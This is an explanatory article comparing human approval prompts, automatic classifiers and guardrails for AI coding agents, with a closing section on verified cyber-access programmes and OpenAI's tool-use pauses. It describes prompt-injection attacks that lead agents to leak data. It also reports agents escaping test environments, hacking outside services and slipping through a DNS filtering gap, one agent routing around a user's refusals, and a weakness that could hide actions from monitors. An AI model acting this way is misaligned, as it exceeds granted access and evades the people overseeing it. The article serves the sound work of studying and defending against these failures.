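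A reported false positive rate of zero needs similar care. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that separates the model from the software that carries out its actions and puts an independent checker between them. In its default setting, the checker blocked 277 of 280 attacks (98.9%) with no false positives. If a test includes fifty harmless actions and the checker blocks none of them, the true false positive rate could still be nearly 6%. At 6% per call, a task with 20 checked calls would have about a 70% chance of at least one false block.

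The system caught the last three attacks only at its strictest setting, and the zero applies only to the default setting. Fokou also sends test calls straight to the checker, without a working agent. This is a sensible way to test whether the checker would still work if an attacker controlled the agent, but it can't show whether an honest agent would finish its task.

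## Does asking a person to approve each action work better?

An operator who doesn't trust an automatic control can make the agent ask a person before each action. In the tests so far, people have approved a large share of the harmful requests, though they seem to judge requests better when the prompt explains what the action would do. The agent also does nothing while it waits for an answer.

### What a prompt costs

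Claude Code's original approval prompts meant that users couldn't start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. If an agent works for *w* seconds between prompts and then waits *d* seconds for each answer, the share of the time it spends working is

$$\frac{w}{w+d}.$$

Suppose an agent must wait for a user's approval after every two minutes of work. It spends 94% of its time working if the user answers in eight seconds, but only 17% if the user is busy elsewhere and takes ten minutes.

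Prompts also take up the user's attention. Answering 200 of them at eight seconds each takes about 27 minutes, plus the time needed to get back to other work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

### How people respond

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97%. When Claude presented a plan for approval instead of a single action, users rejected 39% of the plans.

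Many users turn off some or all of the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that in June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules are very broad: 5% of users allow every shell command, and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

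Salerno and colleagues also surveyed practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people may well overstate their diligence.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents misusing files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (Some reports involve both.)

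People who stop answering prompts may still supervise the agent in other ways. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

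### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

If only one request in a hundred should be refused, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 prompts, ten of them for dangerous commands, and each refuses 30, for an approval rate of 97%. One user reads every prompt and refuses the ten dangerous commands and 20 others she doesn't want. The other refuses prompts at random without reading them, which stops 0.3 dangerous commands on average.

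The 39% rejection rate for plans also doesn't show whether users read the other prompts. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design, but she seldom has a reason to refuse a command that runs the tests. The rate does show that users will say no when the question interests them. Testing whether they read the other prompts requires including a request that they ought to refuse.

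### Anthropic's test

Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

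The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate didn't change with the length of the session.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. They stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

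This is good evidence that people click through prompts, but 13.6% may be a poor estimate of what they would catch at work. The testers had none of their own code or data at stake, so some may have approved the command because they would lose nothing if it deleted everything on a borrowed test machine. They were also being paid to complete a coding task, and refusing a command could get in the way.

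The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the dangerous prompt's position. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published neither the list of commands nor the share of harmless commands that each side refused. That share matters because a control that blocks everything would score 100% on this test. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that people tire of confirming actions, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% and asked for more independent confirmation of what Anthropic says about prompt injection. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a second package, which steals data. A person who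 saw only the download command would have little more information than auto mode.

### Do other tests agree?

Three outside tests also found that people approve many requests they should refuse, though none recorded a rate as high as Anthropic's.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve every action.

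Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to decide whether to approve 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set at the start. In one, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

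The third test is a browser game. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports on 409,000 timed decisions by players.

| Test | Share of requests that were harmful or unrequested | Of these, approved | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 86.4% | Not published |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 55.0% | 8.3% |
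| Yan, asked about every action | 39% | 40.3% | 5.9% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | About a third | Up to 59% for a single command |

People may have approved so much more in Anthropic's test because they had no reason to expect a bad request. In the other three tests, a bad request appeared every two or three prompts. Everyday work might involve hundreds of harmless prompts for each dangerous one, so Anthropic's test is probably the most realistic in this respect. The tests also differ in other ways, and people might welcome some of the unrequested actions in Yan's test. For example, 88% of those asked about every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

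The players in the game seem to have judged commands partly by how they looked. Almost two-thirds approved `npm run analyze`, which sounds like a routine check of the code, even though the history just above the prompt showed that it would send data to an outside server. And 45% refused a harmless command to clear out old build files, presumably because it began with `rm -rf`, which deletes things. So prompts also produce false positives, and the user then loses the blocked work as well as the time spent reading.

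### Manual and automatic sessions in real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

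These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag in each mode. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode and 63 in each did serious harm. If the systems flagged all the harmful sessions, and flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic hasn't published the numbers needed to rule this out.

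Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may differ in ways unrelated to the approval prompts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, quotes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, the manual sessions contain more of the dangerous work and could show more harm even if manual review is safer. Differences in users' experience could also bias the figures in either direction.

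The manual sessions may also include people whose allow rules approve most commands without asking. If so, the comparison gives some evidence about how prompts work as people really use them, but not about how they work when a reviewer reads each one.

Selection also affects the productivity figures. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests, but people who adopt a new mode early may be those who already used agents most. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure how good the changes are. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier research in which changes written with AI received fewer comments and reviews than those written by people alone.

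On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans, which made a fairer comparison possible. Anthropic could compare the output of users who had never chosen a mode, before and after that date, with that of Enterprise customers, whose default hadn't yet changed.

According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Removing most of the prompts should have roughly that effect, and the time saved depends on how quickly users used to answer them. If the gap between prompts grows from two minutes to 18, a user who answers in eight seconds gets about 6% more work per hour from the agent, while one who takes ten minutes gets nearly four times as much. The gain is greatest for people who leave the agent alone, and they couldn't have supervised each step anyway. For example, an engineer at the self-driving company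 Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests.

### Fewer prompts, in better places

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. It concludes that commercial products often make users choose between constant approval prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely control. An obvious compromise is for agents to ask for approval less often.

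Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer judges the first *C* requests perfectly and then gets steadily worse, so that the chance of judging request number *ℓ* correctly is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr).$$

With *C* at 25, the reviewer has an even chance of being right by the fiftieth request. In Turan's set of 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer judged every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer judged only the riskiest 64% and the rest ran automatically. This result follows from an assumed rate of fatigue, and Turan didn't test it on people. Anthropic's testers also did worse as prompts accumulated, but even at the start they caught only about 17% of dangerous actions.

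Cutting the number of prompts may not be enough. For a second group in Yan's study, a model approved eight of the 18 actions automatically and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. They approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than participants who had to decide on all 18. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter much.

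A third group set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Choosing "never" for private data would have blocked every unrequested read without affecting the task, but only ten of the 35 participants did so. Yan's participants felt equally in control under all three systems, although this one was the least effective at stopping unrequested actions.

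What the prompt shows seems to matter more. Hossain and colleagues gave each of four groups a different one:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
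| The same facts, with the consequence summed up in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The sentence for the auditor request states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Each group had only 20 people, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. The gap between the first row and the last is much larger. The fuller prompt takes twice as long to answer, which is tolerable if there are few prompts. Answering 20 of them at 33 seconds each takes 11 minutes, while answering 200 short ones at 16 seconds each takes almost an hour. Most products still use many short prompts. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical prompt shows a raw command on a single line.

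Asking the user to approve a plan replaces many prompts with one, while changing course is still easy. But someone who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later call, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). For example, a user may approve a sensible plan to delete old branches, and the agent may then run a command that includes the release branch.

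Checks partway through a task can catch some of an agent's mistakes. If an agent goes wrong at step 5 of 30 and the user looks only at the end, 25 more steps may have to be redone. A check at step 10 reduces that to five. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (*When Should Users Check?*, 2025) used a model of how long people take to find and repair errors to choose where to place the checks. Among 48 participants, 81% preferred these checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The study measured time lost to ordinary errors, so it doesn't show whether well-placed checks would prevent more harm.

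The remaining option is to ask only before irreversible actions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the user can reverse an action, with a stronger warning if they can't. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Both ideas are sensible, but nobody seems to have tested whether people read prompts more carefully when they appear only for irreversible actions.

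Such a rule would also miss some choices that users care about. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents operating websites. OpenAI's Operator asked before placing an order, but participants were frustrated that agents chose among several suitable options without consulting them.

### Where a person should still decide

Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In its first account of auto mode, it concedes that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully.

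A person may know things that aren't available to the classifier, such as that a job belongs to a colleague or that customers are using a server. High-stakes changes are also a small part of most people's work, so asking about them needn't tire the reviewer, and a half-minute delay is worth it when the command could delete a customer database.

Some of Anthropic's customers divide the work this way. The engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding but approves each comment before Claude posts it on a colleague's pull request. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

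Reviewing only after the work is finished is riskier. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its output but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on the tasks where they missed defects as on the others. A final review also can't stop an agent from deleting a database while it works.

An agent may reach the same result another way even after a timely refusal. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after he refused several of an agent's requests, it stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had set. The approval prompt would need to let him rule out a whole approach as well as a single command, and the harness would have to enforce that decision on every later call.

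## How strict should a limit be?

People and classifiers both stop some harmless actions and let some harmful ones through. A stricter control usually stops more of the harmless actions and lets fewer of the harmful ones through, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### When a block is worth its cost

Suppose a false block costs *B*, an undetected harmful action costs *H*, and blocking fully prevents the harm. If an action has probability *p* of being harmful, allowing it costs *pH* on average and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

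$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If wrongly blocking a command wastes $5 of the user's time and letting it delete a customer's records would cost $5,000, the operator should block it when the chance of deletion is above 5/5,005, or about 0.1%. The operator should therefore block even a command that is 99.8% certain to be harmless.

If the agent can retry in a safer way, a false block might cost only five cents. The threshold then falls to 0.001%, or one in 100,000, which would seem to justify blocking nearly everything, provided the retry succeeds. But a control that strict would probably block the retry too, and the cost would return to $5 or more. *B* therefore depends partly on how strict the control already is.

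Retries can also help an attacker. A blocked agent sometimes does the damage another way, and if blocking therefore prevents only a share *e* of the harm, the threshold becomes *B*/(*B* + *eH*). If *e* is one half, the threshold doubles to about 0.2%.

The formula also treats *H* as a known amount. Suppose 99 in 100 bad deletions cost $100, because there is a backup, and the other one costs $1 million. The average loss is about $10,100, which puts the threshold at 0.05%. An operator who used the typical loss of $100 would set it at 4.8%, nearly a hundred times too high. Almost all of the average loss comes from the rare case, which the operator has had the least chance to observe.

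An operator estimates *p* from past actions, but attackers also adapt. Once a control blocks a suspicious command, they look for an innocent-looking one that does the same thing, so the allowed commands become more dangerous than past records indicate.

Finally, whoever sets the limit may not be the one harmed by its mistakes. If an operator would pay only $50 of the $5,000 loss and the customer the rest, the operator's own threshold is 9% instead of 0.1%, and it will allow far too much. A website deciding whether to block someone's agent has the opposite bias. Most of the harm from a false block falls on the visitor, so unless the site loses a sale, it has little reason not to block on slight suspicion.

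### Why most blocks can be mistakes

To use the threshold, an operator needs to know how likely a flagged action is to be harmful. Calculating this requires both the control's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are harmful.

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works through the problem for intrusion detection, the search for break-ins in computer logs. In his example, 20 out of a million log records a day come from intrusions. A detector that recognised all 20 and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000 would still raise about ten false alarms a day, a third of all its alarms. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a detector more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

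Agents present the same problem. The table applies the false positive rate (0.4%) and false negative rate (17%) that Anthropic reported for auto mode in March to 100,000 actions.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

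When one action in 1,000 is harmful, about five out of six blocks are mistakes, and a user who keeps running into them may well switch the control off. At the costs above, that would be a bad decision. A blocked action has a 17% chance of being harmful, far above the 0.1% threshold, while an allowed action has about a 0.02% chance, well below it. But if the worst outcome were a wrongly labelled bug report that cost $20 to sort out, the threshold would be 20%, and the same blocks would cost more than they saved.

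The base rate also affects whether auto mode's second stage is worth having. At one harmful action in 1,000, the second stage allows about 8,090 harmless actions that the first would have blocked, and about ten harmful ones. With *B* at $5 and *H* at $5,000, it saves about $40,000 in false blocks but adds $52,000 in harm, so using only the stricter first stage would be slightly cheaper. At one in 10,000, the added harm is only $5,200, well below the savings. The two options cost the same at about one in 1,300.

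Few operators could estimate their base rate that precisely, and Anthropic's miss rates come from only 52 actions. The $5 figure also makes the first stage look better than it is, because users would soon lose patience with its frequent interruptions.

### Responses between allowing and blocking

A control doesn't have to choose between letting an action run and stopping it.

| Response | Cost if the action is harmless | Effect if it is harmful |
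|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A delay | Limits damage that builds up, or gives someone time to cancel |
| Narrow permissions | Nothing, unless the task needs what the control removed | Makes the worst outcome less bad |
| Ask | The user's attention, and idle time until the answer | Prevents the harm if the user notices it |
| Revise the plan | Extra model calls | Can remove the harmful part and keep the rest of the task |
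| Block | The action, and perhaps the task | Prevents the harm, unless the agent finds another way |

Asking the user is useful when an action is too risky to ignore but probably harmless. Suppose asking costs 50 cents on average, counting the occasional mistaken refusal, and the user catches 45% of harmful actions, as people did with the ordinary prompt in the test by Hossain and colleagues. With *B* at $5 and *H* at $5,000, asking is the cheapest choice when the probability of harm is between 0.02% and 0.16%. Below that range the operator should allow the action, and above it the operator should block it. If a fuller prompt costs a dollar but lets the user catch 76%, the range becomes 0.03% to 0.33%. If asking costs 50 cents but users catch only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, the range shrinks to between 0.07% and 0.10%.

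Slowing an agent down, like any rate limit, is a weak protection when a single action does the damage. Narrowing permissions works best before the task starts, while the operator can still check which permissions the task needs.

Revising the plan suits a harmless task that contains a harmful instruction. If an agent reads a web page with a planted command in it, blocking the whole task defeats the attacker at the user's expense. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, built a guardrail called TRIAD for this situation. Before each tool call, a separate model examines the user's request, the history, the proposed step and the available tools. It writes a short assessment and picks one of three responses:

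- Proceed: the call runs.
- Update: the agent receives the assessment and writes a new plan, which goes through the same check, up to three times.
- Refuse: the agent explains its refusal and ends the task without calling any more tools.

The checking model is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on 5,288 records of agents at work, with assessments written by GPT-5.4. In the training data, harmless tasks hijacked by an injected instruction were always labeled "update", and requests that were harmful from the start were labeled "refuse".

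Sun and colleagues tested TRIAD on Agent Security Bench, which uses simulated tools and combines 51 harmless tasks with 40 attacker instructions to make 2,040 cases. The table gives results for instructions hidden in a tool's output. Each cell shows the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of users' tasks that the agent completed. ToolSafe is a rival system that judges each tool call safe or unsafe and gives the agent a general hint to try something safer.

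| Agent | No guardrail | ToolSafe | TRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.5% / 1.6% | 10.2% / 16.0% | 6.1% / 61.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 60.2% / 57.7% | 2.9% / 10.1% | 7.7% / 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% / 36.4% | 4.7% / 10.2% | 6.1% / 81.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27.4% / 70.4% | Not reported | 11.4% / 72.8% |

TRIAD cut average attack success from 74.5% to 10.4% and raised average task completion from 28.5% to 68.6%. These averages cover the four agents and include attacks placed directly in the user's request. With three of the agents, ToolSafe stopped most attacks but also most of the users' work.

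The option to revise isn't enough without training. Sun and colleagues gave the same Qwen model all three responses but not the extra training, and it refused much more often. When tool results contained hidden instructions, 5.4% of attacks succeeded and the model finished 26.5% of tasks, compared with 7.8% and 72.7% after training. Training therefore saved about 46 tasks per 100 cases and let through 2.4 more attacks. The training is worthwhile if a successful attack does less harm than about 19 lost tasks. If an attack costs $5,000 and a lost task costs $5, the untrained model is the better choice for these cases.

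All 2,040 cases contained an attack, so the completion rates apply only to tasks under attack. Sun and colleagues also used AgentHarm, a benchmark with harmful and harmless tasks, and combined helpfulness and safety into one score out of 100. The average rose from 62.4 to 80.9 with TRIAD, but an agent that already resists most attacks has less to gain, and GPT-5.1's score fell from 80.3 to 79.7.

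TRIAD also slows the agent down, because every step needs a check and every revision needs another call to the agent's own model. But of 1,885 requests for a new plan, 93.4% were settled after one more attempt, and only 2.5% used up all the allowed attempts.

A guardrail that answers only yes or no can also work well if it accurately distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones. Zheng and colleagues trained one such model, StepGuard, with a method that tracks its accuracy on each kind of action and gives more weight to the kind the model currently classifies less accurately. Compared with ordinary training, this narrowed the gap between the two accuracies from 13 percentage points to eight and let agents complete up to 6.7 points more of their work, while attack success rose by only 0.3 points. On two benchmarks, agents guarded by StepGuard had 77.3% fewer successful attacks than unguarded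 agents and completed only 2.8 points less of their work.

A guardrail that is equally accurate on harmful and legitimate actions doesn't always minimize total damage. Suppose a missed harmful action does 1,000 times as much damage as a false block. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, raising either error rate by one percentage point adds about the same damage. If one in 100 is harmful, an extra point of missed harm adds ten times as much damage as an extra point of false blocks, so the operator should want a stricter guardrail.

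### Limits that depend on who is asking

A company's security staff may ask an agent to test whether a flaw in their web server is exploitable, and an attacker who plans to use the flaw may make the same request. If one such request in 100 from unknown users is harmful, but only one in 10,000 from verified professionals, a limit that blocks requests with more than a 0.1% chance of harm would stop the unknown users but not the verified professionals.

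Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes on this principle. Anthropic blocks some "dual use" security work, which can help both attackers and defenders, by default and lets defenders apply to its free Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic says people don't need the programme to review code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts, but may need it to validate exploits or run authorised penetration tests. The newest models have three tiers of access. Organisations that use the API or an Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while customers on smaller plans can apply only for Defense Access. Applicants must identify themselves, describe their work and confirm that they have the security controls their tier requires.

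In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* announced an expansion of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, along with a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* says the model has a lower "refusal boundary" for legitimate requests. OpenAI says members still may not steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation. Daybreak, its newer scheme for vetted customers, also asks applicants for identification and details of their work, though OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these measures won't prevent all misuse.

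The blocks have stopped legitimate researchers. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that a researcher who tried to resume several exploit-development sessions in Claude Code got the same error each time, and that others in the field had similar trouble. Once the system had flagged part of a conversation as a violation, it could reject even a harmless follow-up, so researchers had to start over. One called the experience "absolutely obnoxious". A false block of this kind loses a whole session's context, a much greater setback than the single retry that Anthropic describes for auto mode.

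Verification can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning and the programme approved them about three hours later. It describes the original block as correct, because the system had no information yet about who was asking.

However, approval doesn't prevent all false positives. Fintable (2026) posted a copy of an e-mail in which Anthropic's safeguards team tells a member that blocks within the approved scope may be mistakes and offers a form for reporting them. Some work, such as developing ransomware, stays blocked for everyone.

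People without the right credentials may find it hard to get approved. AppSec Santa infers from the early approvals that Anthropic looks for public work tied to an organisation, such as published research, conference talks or a security firm with customers. A student or self-taught researcher may have none of these, and may need the tools to produce work that would qualify. Anthropic accepts independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, but only for Defense Access. They have to join an organisation to get a higher tier.

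Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the programme to the checks banks run on their customers, in which unusual activity brings closer scrutiny. The comparison suggests why penetration testers have so much trouble. Their job is to behave like attackers, so they will always look unusual next to other users. Helton also finds it unclear whether Anthropic is mainly concerned with safety or with its own legal liability.

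The privacy objection is more concrete, since Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data. When the *Cyber Use Case* form circulated in April, organisations with a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their prompts and replies, weren't eligible, and the form directed them to a sales representative. Anthropic can hardly investigate misuse without records. But a consultant testing a client's systems may have promised not to share details of unrepaired flaws, and a store of such details would be valuable to a thief.

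A verified account, like a signed web request, stays valid if an attacker takes it over or hijacks the agent. The attacker then gets the account's wider access, so a verified account needs closer monitoring even though its owner is less likely to cause harm.

### OpenAI's pause on tool use

The strictest limit is to stop all tool use. OpenAI did this with its most capable models in September 2026, its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

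The earlier pause followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also suspended reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

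After July, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain capability level. Simple detectors check every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

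On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot even though it should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The agent was looking for a person described in a blog post. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it wrote code to query other search engines, but this failed at first. It then found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and reached the chatbot.

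OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its systems for other gaps. It also decided never to resume training the model, although the training had correctly penalised the model's behaviour.

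OpenAI said it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The word "internal" suggests that the pause applied to OpenAI's own research and that customers' agents kept running.

During those 11 days, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression program widely used on the web, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A pause prevents harm while it lasts and gives the operator time to find out how likely the harm was. In this case the risk was evidently higher than OpenAI had assumed. The threshold formula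 leaves out the benefit of learning this.

The cost is much less clear. OpenAI lost 11 days of work on its most capable models and abandoned one training run, but doesn't seem to have published a dollar figure. It says only that the measures it took after July brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that its safety requirements slow the release of new models, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back. The pause can't account for all of that delay, since OpenAI held the model back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

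A narrower restriction has replaced the pause. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, so an agent can use tools again but only inside a closed network. It is uncertain whether the network will stay closed. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.
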